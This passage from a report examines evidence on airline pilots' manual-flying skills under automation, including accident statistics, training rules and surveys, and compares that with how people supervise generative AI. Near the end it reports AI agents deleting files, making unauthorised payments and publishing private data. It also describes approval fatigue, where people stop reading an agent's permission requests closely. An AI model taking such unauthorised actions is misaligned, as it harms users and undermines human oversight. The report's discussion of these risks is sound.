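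Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The table uses the same 5 percent risk of a false alarm and about an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The last column assumes 21 million flights a year, the number these jets made in 2025.

| Change to detect | Fatal accidents expected at the old rate | Flights needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles, old rate known | 10 | 250 million | 12 |
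| Rate rises by half, old rate known | About 30 | 750 million | 36 |
| Rate rises by a fifth, old rate known | About 170 | 4.2 billion | 200 |
| One cohort has twice the rate of another | About 20 in each cohort | 1 billion in total | 48 |

Comparing two cohorts takes more flights because chance affects both accident counts. Suppose the older cohort is expected to have 10 accidents and the younger one 20. If by chance the older pilots have 14 and the younger ones have 17, the difference shrinks from 10 to 3. The figure of a billion flights assumes that both cohorts fly equally often. If one flies much less, the comparison needs even more flights.

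Flying also keeps getting safer, so weaker pilots could add to the risk for years without the overall accident rate rising. Counting only accidents in which the crew lost control would leave even fewer to study, since the newest jets had no fatal accidents of this kind between 2016 and 2025.

Airline accidents also involve crews of at least two pilots, and airlines often pair an older captain with a younger first officer, as on Colgan 3407. Suppose young first officers are twice as likely as older ones to crash when they are flying, and they fly half the time. Their crews' accident rate would then be only 50 percent higher. Detecting that increase would take about three times as many flights as detecting a doubling. Counting only the pilot who was flying would reduce this dilution, but captains may keep the difficult landings for themselves, and the other pilot's failure to notice a problem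 often contributes to the accident.

### Age, date and generation

Even unlimited data would leave another problem. A pilot born in 1970 might take a hand-flying test at 30 and again at 55, and a pilot born in 1995 might take the same test at 30.

| Pilot | Year of test | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1970 | 2000 | 30 | 80 |
| Born 1970 | 2025 | 55 | 80 |
| Born 1995 | 2025 | 30 | 70 |

One explanation is never-skilling, meaning that the younger pilot's generation never learned to fly as well, and that neither age nor the passing years made any difference. The three scores fit equally well if every pilot lost 10 points between 2000 and 2025 because airlines did less hand-flying, while the older pilot gained 10 points from 25 years of experience. That explanation combines skill decay with the younger pilot's ordinary inexperience.

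Each comparison involves two variables and can't separate their effects. The two pilots differ in both generation and age when compared in 2025, and in both generation and date when compared at age 30. Over 25 years, the older pilot's age and the date change together.

Testing thousands more pilots would not separate the effects of age, test year and birth year, because a pilot's birth year equals the test year minus the pilot's age. Suppose a score changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, changes the predicted score by *k* × (age + birth year − test year), which is zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit the same scores. Grouping pilots by when they trained has the same problem, since the training year equals the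 test year minus the years since training.

This also weakens one of the more reassuring results from the simulator studies. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study, captains and first officers on the same fleet flew about equally well despite having trained about 12 years apart. But the captains could have learned to fly better and then lost that advantage as they aged.

Researchers can make progress by directly measuring the things that age and date are proxies for, such as recent practice. Two 40-year-old pilots tested on the same day may have made 3 and 16 landings in the past month, so researchers can separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and date. A sudden change in training would also help. If a flight school replaced its round dials in one year and the next class flew much worse, ageing or a gradual change in the industry would be unlikely to explain the drop.

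### What the 2013 review counted

The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the broadest search for these problems in safety data. The working group, whose members came from the FAA, airlines, manufacturers, the pilots' union and universities, studied 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, 734 reports to NASA's incident reporting system, and observers' records from 9,155 ordinary flights. More than 60 percent of the accidents involved what the group called a manual-handling error.

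That is weaker evidence of poor hand-flying than it looks, because the category also included setting the wrong flaps, thrust or speed brakes, and even missing a taxiway. For accidents, the working group also counted mismanagement of the autothrottle. An error like the Asiana 214 pilot's would therefore count as manual handling, although it came from misunderstanding the automation.

The choice of accidents also makes handling errors look more common than they are among all accidents. The group included only accidents in which the management of the aircraft's path or energy played a part, and left out, for example, aircraft straying onto a runway. The reviewers had to agree on how to classify each case, but they relied on what investigators had written and could not count errors the investigators did not mention.

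One accident could fall into several categories. In more than half the accidents, the pilots had become too detached from the flying to take over properly. In 27 percent, someone had selected the wrong automation mode, and in about a quarter, the pilots had been overconfident in the automation. The handling errors tended to occur alongside a poor understanding of the automation and difficulty taking over from it. The review is therefore good evidence that these problems occur together in accidents, but it can't show how many pilots had lost the ability to fly by hand.

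The 60 percent figure also does not establish a trend, though officials have described manual-handling errors as increasing. The FAA cited such an increase in January 2013 when it encouraged airlines to allow more hand-flying, according to Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a paper on keeping people able to check automated work. The FAA based that advice partly on the working group's preliminary results. Errors may have increased, but showing this would require comparable figures from an earlier period and the number of flights in each period.

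The working group also interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. Almost all mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few had direct evidence, because "specific data on manual handling skills usually are not collected". Some worried about never-skilling too, since pilots with little manual experience might get few chances to gain more at an airline.

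### Recordings of ordinary flights

Flight recordings are the most obvious place to look for such evidence, because accidents are rare and recordings also show smaller errors that happen more often. If pilots let their speed fall too low on one landing in 100, an analyst would expect ten such errors in 1,000 landings. A large airline makes that many landings in about a day, although the sample should include many different pilots. Recordings also include control movements, so researchers could look for the differences in smoothness that Ebbatson measured in a simulator.

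Flight data recordings mostly show how well the autopilot flies, and pilots choose when to switch it off. A pilot who hand-flies only in calm weather, or only for the last 500 feet, may look better than one who practises in gusty winds. An analyst would have to compare pilots flying by hand in similar conditions, and separate those following the flight director's guidance from those using only the basic instruments.

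The recordings could at least show how much pilots practise. However, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine this. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but they said that no industry-wide analysis had validated the estimate. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

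The amount of practice probably varied a good deal between airlines. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the inspector general that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. If nobody records these differences, an analyst could easily mistake the effect of an airline's policy for that of a pilot's generation.

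Outside researchers also have trouble getting the recordings. The working group could not get broad access to them or to the confidential reports that pilots file with their own airlines. Some airlines had become reluctant to share those reports after their use in a civil lawsuit over an accident.

### Observers in the cockpit

In jump-seat observation, a trained observer rides in the cockpit and records the crew's errors and good decisions. This provides information about safe flights, which accident reports lack. In the working group's data, observers recorded a malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, while investigators cited a malfunction in 15 percent of the accidents. Without the figure for normal flights, someone could take the accident figure as a sign that malfunctions are unusually common in accidents.

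Observers can also see how crews handle manoeuvres they rarely perform. When crews abandoned an unstable approach, 98 percent of the climbs that followed went outside some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Pilots and instructors told the working group that this manoeuvre is difficult because a light aircraft with a lot of thrust climbs quickly towards a low altitude limit while the automation changes modes. Lack of practice may partly explain the result, but the observations can't separate its effect from the difficulty of the task.

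An airline can repeat the observations every few years to see whether its crews are improving. Comparing generations this way is harder, because the crews know they are being watched and the observer mostly sees automated flight.

### Simulator checks

Simulator checks look more promising because airline pilots take them throughout their careers. Each result has a name and a date, so an airline could follow a cohort for decades. But the rules the auditors reviewed let pilots use varying amounts of automation. An examiner told the inspector general that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a check, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

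Neither the FAA nor the airlines tracked which training exercises pilots flew manually. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. A pilot's file could therefore show 20 years of passed checks but little about how well that pilot flew on raw data.

Some exercises do require hand-flying, but trainers told the working group that these are repetitive and that pilots know them well in advance. A pilot may be good at handling a rehearsed engine failure without being good at anything less familiar. Airlines also change their exercises and standards over time, so a fall in average marks could mean that examiners had become stricter.

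The inspector general recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training to gain, keep and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to new training requirements it had already adopted. The inspector general was not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew those requirements would be enough.

### Has automation trouble become more common?

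Pilots also report their own mistakes to a NASA system. According to General Aviation News' *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026), the aviation data company AviatorDB found that automation-related reports rose from 8.6 percent of all filings with the system in 2015 to 11.2 percent in 2024. The article presents this as evidence that pilots are becoming dangerously dependent on automation, mainly in private flying.

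With so many reports, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with pilots' skills. The share of automation reports can rise because other reports have become less common. Suppose pilots filed 86 automation reports and 914 others in 2015. If they filed 86 automation reports again in 2024 but only 682 others, the share would rise from 8.6 to 11.2 percent.

The claim also lacks a measure of exposure, such as the number of hours pilots flew with automation. The share of filings rose by about 30 percent. Automated flying could have grown by as much as more small aircraft got autopilots and screens, which would explain the rise even if each hour was no more likely to lead to a report. Pilots may also have become more willing to report confusion about automation after hearing so many warnings about it.

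An earlier surge shows that reports can increase even when pilots have not lost skill. Almost 60 percent of the NASA reports in the 2013 review involved an aircraft straying to one side of its route. The working group plotted these by month and found a peak around late 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth introduced departure routes that relied on newer navigation systems. The reports fell again at about the time the airports withdrew the routes.

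Even a real increase in automation trouble would not necessarily mean that pilots had become worse at hand-flying. AviatorDB's category includes autopilot confusion and unexpected mode changes, which fit Vanderburgh's complaint about the misuse of automation better than the claim that pilots can't fly without it. The company also found dozens of fatal accidents in which investigators cited a pilot's inability to fly without automation. Like the three famous airline crashes, these accidents can't show how common the problem is or whether it is growing.

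AviatorDB runs a data platform and benefits from attention to its analysis, so someone independent should repeat the analysis and account for the number of flights. Voluntary reports are still useful for finding confusing procedures and designs, because pilots can explain what they were thinking. They are less useful for finding poor handling. The working group noticed that most handling errors that pilots reported differed from those in accidents, which included incorrect recoveries from stalls and other upsets. Pilots may not notice such errors in their own flying.

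More frequent problems may also be a poor guide to future crashes. The working group found no simple relationship between the number of incidents of a given kind and the number of related accidents. For example, air traffic controllers may notice when an aircraft strays off its route, but they are less likely to notice when one is about to stall.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would measure the skills directly. Researchers could randomly choose newly trained pilots at several airlines and test them in a simulator before their first airline flight. They would retest them about every two years and add a new group of trainees each time. New pilots have similar amounts of experience, so a difference between groups on their first test would be much easier to attribute to training or selection than a difference between captains and first officers.

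Each pilot would get advance notice and then fly a standard approach and missed approach on raw data. The researchers would keep the aircraft type, weather and scoring the same from year to year, and measure speed, path and control movements instead of relying only on examiners' marks. They would also ask the pilots to navigate without the flight management computer, since the pilots in Casner's study did that badly.

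The pilots would also diagnose instrument failures, which would differ each time so they could not memorise the answers. Gan and Gan recommend including cases where nothing is wrong, because otherwise someone who always reports a fault would appear to have perfect judgement. They use the standard measure *d′*, which converts the detection and false-alarm rates to positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first.

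Suppose one group of pilots detects 80 percent of faults and raises false alarms in 10 percent of normal cases, for a *d′* of 2.12. Another group detects 90 percent but raises false alarms in 25 percent, for a *d′* of 1.96. The second group finds more faults but is slightly worse at telling a faulty instrument from a working one. According to Gan and Gan, 100 faulty and 100 normal cases would typically leave a standard error of about 0.25. That is larger than the difference between these groups, so researchers would have to combine results from many pilots.

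The hand-flying test would need only about 50 pilots in each cohort to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in their scores, or about 140 in each to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. These figures assume the same 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference as before. Comparing fatal accidents takes a billion flights and can detect only a much larger difference.

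The researchers would also need a record of each pilot's age, total hours, aircraft type and training, including how much of that training was flown without a flight director or moving map. They should measure recent practice from flight recordings rather than pilots' memories. These records would replace much of the guesswork about what age, date and generation each represent, although the arithmetic link between the three would remain.

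To find out whether practice preserves skill, researchers would have to control who gets it. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a new automated tool to different teams in a random order and testing people's unaided ability as the tool spreads. An airline could do the reverse by adding raw-data practice at its bases in a random order. Every pilot would eventually get the practice, and until then researchers could compare the bases that had it with those still waiting.

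The first test would record how well each pilot flew at the start, so their response to practice could also help to distinguish skills that had decayed from skills they had never learned.

Such a study would take at least a decade, and pilots would probably take part only if their scores could not affect their jobs. It would also start too late to settle part of the generational claim. Researchers can still test pilots who learned to fly on round dials, but these pilots are now middle-aged or close to retirement, and nobody gave them the same test when they were 25.

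## How do rules, simulators and checks keep pilots' skills up?

Airline pilots have to make regular takeoffs and landings, pass simulator checks about once a year, and practise recovering from stalls and other upsets. These requirements probably protect basic handling fairly well. They do less to protect pilots' ability to navigate without the computer and diagnose unfamiliar failures, which the 747 pilots in Casner's study found hardest. Regulators now recommend practising these mental skills too, but airlines don't have to follow the advice.

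Regulators and airlines acted on some of the warnings about automation, so as accidents fell, pilots were both using more automation and training to cope without it. The safety record therefore does not show the effect of automation alone. Without that training, it might have been much worse or hardly different.

### What pilots have to do

The table summarises the system in 2026.

| Measure | What it involves | How often | Skills it mainly maintains |
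|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Flying light aircraft by hand, then learning the airliner in a simulator | Once, with a new course for each aircraft type | Basic handling and instrument flying |
| Recent-experience rule (US) | Three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type or a simulator | Every 90 days | Takeoff and landing |
| Recurrent checks | A simulator check and a check on a normal flight | About once a year | Emergency drills and procedures |
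| Upset prevention and recovery training | Stalls, unusual attitudes and related exercises | On qualifying for a type, then in recurrent training | Recognising and recovering from a loss of control |
| Evidence-based training | Exercises that the airline chooses using safety data | In recurrent training, at airlines that use it | Whatever the data suggest is weak, including decision-making |

The recent-experience rule has the shortest interval. Its current text, *Pilot qualification* in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lets pilots make all three takeoffs and landings in a simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under a check pilot's supervision. These must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline is allowed to use.

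The rule does not set a minimum time for hand-flying. The low-hour first officers in Todd and Thomas's study typically hand-flew for about 55 seconds before landing. At that rate, the three required landings would include less than three minutes of hand-flown approach in three months. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study averaged roughly 7 to 10 landings in 90 days, well above the minimum, but still flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. A pilot who only just meets the rule is therefore likely to be rusty at hand-flying.

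Gan and Gan compare this rule with the one for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. The nuclear minimum is much higher, but an operator could meet it by watching a plant run normally. Most working airline pilots also spend far more than 60 hours a quarter in the cockpit. Neither rule requires people to show what they can do when the automation stops, although nuclear operators also take an operating test and practise certain abnormal events every year.

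Annual checks test pilots directly, but on a limited range of tasks. Leonidov notes that US and European rules both require these checks but don't require more frequent hand-flying practice. Examiners often focus on whether pilots manage the automation properly, and any hand-flying tends to be a brief part of a longer exercise.

Upset training has been compulsory since 2019. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a steep bank or a stall. US airlines must now teach hand-flown exercises that include slow flight, flying without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from upsets and bounced landings, and preventing and recovering from stalls. Several of these address gaps exposed by the crashes of Air France 447 and Colgan 3407.

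In evidence-based training, an airline chooses exercises using data from accidents, normal flights and earlier training, and instructors grade pilots on broad abilities such as manual control, problem solving and managing workload. This should help the airline find weaknesses that a fixed list of manoeuvres would miss. But it depends on the data, and the inspector general's audit found that few airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. An airline that does not record raw-data flying may never notice that its pilots are getting worse at it.

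### How the official advice changed

In *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert from January 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots "appropriate opportunities" to hand-fly, for example when workload was low. It also noted that each pilot on a long-haul flight gets less practice because these flights carry extra pilots.

The FAA's second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further by recommending that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially entire flights, when conditions allowed. It also recommended that airlines let pilots turn off the flight director and autothrottle. Airlines were advised to let the captain decide when hand-flying was sensible and to avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night.

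The FAA also advised airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, without scientific evidence for them. This is reasonable because nobody knows how much practice is enough, but it leaves airlines without a minimum to meet.

The FAA then issued a much longer advisory circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022). According to Werfelman's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (2022), the FAA drafted it partly because of persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation. That concern is closer to Vanderburgh's original complaint than to the claim that pilots can't fly by hand.

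The circular treats hand-flying as partly a mental skill, because pilots must calculate and visualise to plan a flight path, and may have to do this without a moving map or flight management computer (FMC) when flying on raw data. The FAA also reports a pattern of manual flying errors in accidents and incidents involving abnormal situations, and says these errors are related to weak cognitive skills. It wants pilots to be able to hand-fly at any time, even for a whole flight. Airlines have to teach the exercises on the compulsory list, but the circular itself has no legal force.

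The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2013) at first took almost the same position, in a bulletin on manual flying published three months after the first FAA alert. The revised version, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), refers airlines to the FAA's circular but is more cautious about extensive hand-flying on normal flights. EASA recommends that airlines assess carefully when pilots should practise, and use flight data to check whether precision suffers. These recommendations are not mandatory either.

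### What airlines allow and what pilots do

IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020) gives the broadest picture of how airlines treat hand-flying. IATA sent a survey to more than 8,000 people in aviation and received answers from 5,650 pilots, 56 percent of them captains.

Only 36 percent of the pilots surveyed said their airline allowed and supported hand-flying without limitations. The figure was 57 percent among pilots based in Europe and 13 percent among those in the Middle East and North Africa. Some airlines prohibited raw-data approaches in any weather or required the autothrottle to stay on. Others encouraged pilots to turn off all the automation when conditions were good. Some respondents reported flying raw-data approaches at least once a month.

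In an IATA survey, 44 percent of the pilots who answered said they flew none of their approaches with the autopilot and autothrottle off. The share rose to 53 percent for approaches with the flight director off as well, so more than half of these pilots apparently never practised raw-data approaches on ordinary flights.

The answers about the autopilot alone are harder to interpret. Nineteen percent of pilots said they never flew an approach with it off, and 16 percent said they always did. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot before landing, so some probably counted the last minute of hand-flying while others counted only approaches flown by hand from much further out.

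Hand-flying was especially rare in the cruise, where only 168 of 3,778 pilots (about 4 percent) reported doing it recently. Regulations require the autopilot in the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation, so pilots can't normally practise there. IATA found that they rarely trained for high-altitude, high-speed flight in the simulator either. The Air France 447 copilots had the same gap in their training, and it had apparently not closed a decade later.

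The most common reason pilots gave for avoiding hand-flying was bad weather or poor visibility, followed by traffic. Many also mentioned fatigue and workload. One pilot would hand-fly the first leg of the day with cloud at 800 feet, but would leave the autopilot on late at night after six legs.

Some pilots also feared punishment. One wrote that the airline used flight data to punish pilots, so they kept the autopilot on from 200 feet after takeoff until 500 feet before landing. Another said the manuals seemed to encourage hand-flying, but the airline punished any incident it led to. IATA did not count how many pilots felt this way, but it recommended that airlines monitor hand-flying without punishing pilots for what the data show.

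The survey shows the range of policies better than it shows how common each one is worldwide. More than a quarter of the pilots who gave their region were based in the Middle East and North Africa, and only 4 percent in North America. Fewer than 3,300 pilots answered the questions about how they flew their approaches, and those who cared most about hand-flying may have been more likely to reach those questions. The survey also predates the FAA's circular, so practice may have changed since.

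### Rehearsed emergencies and unexpected ones

A pilot can pass every check and still cope badly with an emergency that looks different from the training exercise. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in 2013 with 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society describes the experiment in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

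The researchers first presented emergencies just as pilots practise them, and all 18 pilots responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

Skill decay does not explain this difference well, because the pilots could still carry out the responses but had trouble recognising when to use them. Geven, an airline pilot, argued that recognition is a separate skill, which people have to learn and predictable drills do not teach. On that view, many pilots never learned it, and the cause was the drills rather than the automation. Surprise could also have made it harder for them to use skills they did have.

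The researchers recommended varying the exercises and sometimes surprising pilots. A Dutch simulator experiment later tested this advice with 20 airline pilots, using a model of a small twin-propeller aircraft that most of them had little experience with. All 20 practised engine and rudder failures. Ten knew in advance what would fail and repeated each exercise in a block. The other ten got the failures in a mixed order, with different timing and winds, and often had to work out what had gone wrong.

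The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but they did better in a surprise test and understood the problem better. In the test, one engine gradually lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. At low speed the controls could no longer hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust, so the pilots had to find a way to land that they hadn't practised, such as keeping the speed up or using very little power.

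The benefit did not clearly extend to other kinds of surprise. In a separate test, where the airspeed display gradually began to read too low, the two groups did not differ significantly. With only ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests that varied practice mainly helps pilots apply the principles they have practised. The tests also took place straight after training, so the experiment cannot show whether the advantage would last until the next annual session.

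The evidence on upset training is less direct. The newest jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents between 2016 and 2025, but that run began three years before the training became compulsory, and envelope protection probably explains much of it. In Casner's experiment, nearly all of the 16 pilots followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning sounded. Repeating it with pilots who have since had upset training might be a more useful test, because it could show whether they now notice the problem sooner.

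### Do the rules reach the skills that fade most?

The recent-experience rule hardly tests navigation or diagnosis. A pilot can follow the flight management computer's route almost to the runway, disconnect the autopilot, land, and count that landing towards the three the rule requires.

Outside the airlines, US pilots who fly on instruments have to meet a broader requirement. According to *14 CFR 61.57*, a summary of the rule, they must log six instrument approaches in six months, and also practise holding patterns and intercepting and tracking courses. Adding those tasks to the airline rule would achieve little unless pilots had to do them without the computer, since airline pilots already fly approaches and follow courses all the time with the computer doing the navigation.

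In the compulsory simulator exercises, a hand-flown departure and arrival can require a pilot to plan ahead, and flying without reliable airspeed requires knowing how the aircraft should behave. How much thinking the exercises require depends on which automated systems the instructor leaves on and whether the events surprise the pilot. The FAA, like the trainers in the 2013 review, warns that many hand-flown exercises are "well-known and repetitive".

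As an alternative, the FAA suggests a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out, with no flight director, autothrottle or guidance from air traffic control. The pilot would have to judge when to descend and slow down, which the Asiana 214 crew did badly.

Elsewhere the circular is less demanding. It lists five example combinations of autopilot, flight director and autothrottle for pilots to practise with, but an airline could use all five and never require its pilots to fly without the magenta line that shows the route on the map.

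Pilots also have fewer chances to practise the old methods on normal flights. Many airports have replaced conventional arrival and departure routes with ones designed for computer navigation, and some of IATA's respondents opposed hand-flying the new routes because of the workload. Pilots may therefore have to practise with radio beacons mostly in the simulator, where time is also needed for engine failures, stalls and other exercises.

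### The case against practising with passengers aboard

Hand-flying leaves the pilot less attention for traffic, weather or planning. The other pilot also has to watch the flight path more closely while handling the radio and checklists. Passengers get a slightly less precise flight so that their pilot will be better prepared for an emergency that will probably never happen. One pilot told IATA that almost all his colleagues saw hand-flying as a safety risk, while admitting that a lack of practice was also a risk.

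The hand-flown approach to East Midlands that ended in a tail strike shows this danger, since the autopilot could probably have kept the aircraft on the correct path. If many crews practised in similar conditions, they might cause more accidents than they prevented. Simulator practice avoids that risk and lets pilots try things that would be reckless with passengers aboard.

This is a good argument against hand-flying in bad weather, in heavy traffic or when the crew are tired. It is much weaker on a quiet, clear day, when the other pilot can monitor closely and either of them can re-engage the autopilot. Flying by hand only in easy conditions limits what pilots learn, so they still need the simulator for the harder cases. But an annual session can't give a long-haul pilot the regular practice that the simulator studies linked to accuracy in basic control.

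The right amount of hand-flying on passenger flights is therefore uncertain. EASA's advice to monitor precision could help airlines find it, but they would need to compare hand-flown approaches only with others flown by hand in similar conditions. Otherwise the pilots who practise most may look the least precise, and an airline that punishes deviations would teach them to leave the autopilot on.

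## How far is supervising generative AI like supervising an autopilot?

A lawyer checking a brief that generative AI has drafted and a pilot watching an autopilot both have to catch mistakes in work they are not doing themselves. The lawyer usually has hours to find a mistake, while the pilot may have seconds. But mistakes in the brief are harder to notice, because a wrong sentence looks just like a right one and no alarm sounds.

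The comparison therefore works well for attention and misplaced trust, but badly for emergencies. It fits better as AI makes fewer mistakes, because the people checking its work then have to watch for rare errors.

### Who makes the comparison

Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz (2023) make the main published case for the comparison in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*. They draw four lessons from aviation: people are bad at watching for rare events, struggle to take over suddenly, lose skills they don't use, and trust the machine too much. For the first, they cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people found it hard to keep watching for more than about half an hour.

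Sellen and Horvitz call the AI a "co-pilot" to stress that the human gives the orders and takes responsibility. The word implies considerable competence, because an airline copilot holds a licence and can land the aircraft alone if the captain falls ill. Microsoft also has an interest in the metaphor, since it sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. Sellen and Horvitz's example of misplaced trust is the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which junior crew were reluctant to challenge their captain, so there the AI corresponds to the captain rather than the copilot.

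Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's argument in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She explains her five ironies in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's interview *Five AI paradoxes*. The first, that AI has no common sense, described the systems of the time. The other four may last longer: people struggle to understand AI, they monitor it poorly, its faults become harder to see as it improves, and it becomes harder to know how far to trust it as it becomes able to do more kinds of work.

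*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compared decades of research on automation with early studies of people using AI. It found that people had moved from producing work to evaluating it, and some programmers described using an AI coding assistant as a "proofreading task". The paper is about lost productivity, though. The studies it reviewed are also now old for this field, so its finding that AI helped mostly with easy tasks may not hold for newer models. But the difficulty of understanding code that someone else wrote depends less on how good the model is.

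More recent papers often start from this comparison. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, call aviation a "relevant parallel", and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls it the "best-established template" for how AI might affect skills. Whether aviation is a good template depends on how similar the two kinds of supervision are.

### Who objects to it

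Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, argues that the autopilot comparison fits medicine badly. He is a physician responding to a colleague whose flight had landed automatically in fog and who hoped AI would one day handle the hardest diagnoses the same way. He says automatic landing does one narrow job on a known runway after extensive testing, while a difficult diagnosis is ambiguous and doctor and patient may not even agree on the goal.

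He also says that responsibility is clear when an aircraft lands itself and unclear when an AI system misses a cancer. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because French courts disagreed for years about who was responsible for the crash of Flight 447.

But Lazarus mainly objects to handing decisions over to AI. He recommends a different aviation model, the pilot who knows how automation fails and when to question the instruments. That is close to what Sellen and Horvitz want. Air Facts Journal, a pilots' magazine, similarly tells readers to stay in command of ChatGPT as they would of an autopilot. But it warns against stretching the analogy, because generative AI, unlike deterministic software, can give different outputs for the same input.

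Others think the job is more like managing people. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, says that someone in charge of several AI agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps) has to divide up the work, set limits and give feedback, as well as watch for trouble. He calls this a leadership role that few people have trained for. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers running several coding agents at once, six participants described the work in terms of managing people. Some researchers matched agents to tasks by their "background", as they would with research assistants.

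Supervising a junior lawyer is a better comparison than supervising an autopilot for the start of the job, since pilots don't negotiate with an autopilot over what a good flight would be. It is less helpful for the checking, because a senior lawyer learns over the years which junior is careless with dates, and the junior remembers being corrected. An AI system may make a mistake that no junior would make, and the next version may make different ones.

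### The two jobs compared

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for a 20-page brief, and the draft cites 30 cases. The draft has three errors: one case does not exist, another does not support the point it is cited for, and a recent ruling that defeats the main argument is missing.

| | Pilot watching an autopilot | Lawyer checking the brief | Engineer reviewing generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the machine errs | Rarely, though it may do something the crew did not intend | Depends on the task and the model | Depends on the task and the model |
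| Whether errors announce themselves | Many failures set off an alarm; a wrong mode may appear only as a word on a display | No | Some crash the program or fail a test; others do neither |
| Time to act | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days before filing | Hours or days before release, but less if an agent is already acting |
| Independent check | Other instruments, the second pilot, sometimes the view outside | Legal databases for the citations; only judgement for the argument | Tests and other reviewers |
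| Feedback | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months | Minutes from a test, perhaps years for a security flaw |
| Breadth of the task | Flying one type of aircraft, with a fixed set of modes | Almost any legal question | Almost any program |
| Changes to the tool | Slow, with a course for each new aircraft type | Possible within months | Possible within months |

### More time to think

The lawyer's biggest advantage over the pilot is time to think. An aircraft keeps moving while its crew thinks, and Flight 447 was soon falling at 10,000 feet a minute. The lawyer can read the draft twice, ask a colleague or throw it away. There is no sudden handover, so someone who has not followed the work can catch up before deciding anything. Friedrichsen quotes Bainbridge's remark that people working without time pressure can be "impressive problem solvers".

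But he doubts that employers will allow the time. They buy AI to get work done faster, and checking everything at human speed loses much of that gain. If the lawyer spends 15 minutes on each of the 30 cases, the citations alone take seven and a half hours. A firm that budgets two hours for the whole review takes away most of the lawyer's advantage over a pilot, which is having time to check.

Agents reduce the advantage further, because they act as well as write. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists agents deleting files, making unauthorised payments and publishing private data. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them. Many agents ask for permission before they act, but people who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Pilots mostly don't have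 this problem, because no autopilot asks the crew to approve each movement of the controls.

### Mistakes without an alarm

When the autopilot disconnected on Flight 447, the crew knew at once that they had to fly. A lawyer gets no such signal when an AI system invents a case, but can find the error by looking the case up. Reading a real case will show whether the AI has misused it. A missing ruling is harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to check. The lawyer must already know about it or research the question independently, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Simkute and colleagues cite an early study in which law exam answers produced with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues.

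Aviation does have silent errors, and these are the best comparison with generative AI. Near Cali, the autopilot turned the aircraft accurately towards the wrong beacon. On Asiana 214, the only sign that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed was the word HOLD. In both cases the automation worked as designed, but the pilots had misunderstood what they had told it to do. A lawyer can have the same trouble with an AI draft that competently answers a slightly different question from the one intended.

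Friedrichsen describes how easily people miss such errors when they supervise coding agents. Before starting work, an agent often presents a plan, which can run to a hundred lines or more, all in the same confident tone. Most plans are fine, but occasionally one contains a false step far into the text, and the engineer approves it. Friedrichsen contrasts this with industrial control rooms, where designers have worked hard to make rare faults obvious.

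Sellen and Horvitz suggest that AI systems should show well-calibrated confidence levels, so that statements marked 90 percent certain are right about 90 percent of the time. This would be the closest thing to a warning light. It could help the lawyer find the invented case, but probably not the missing ruling, because there would be no statement to mark.

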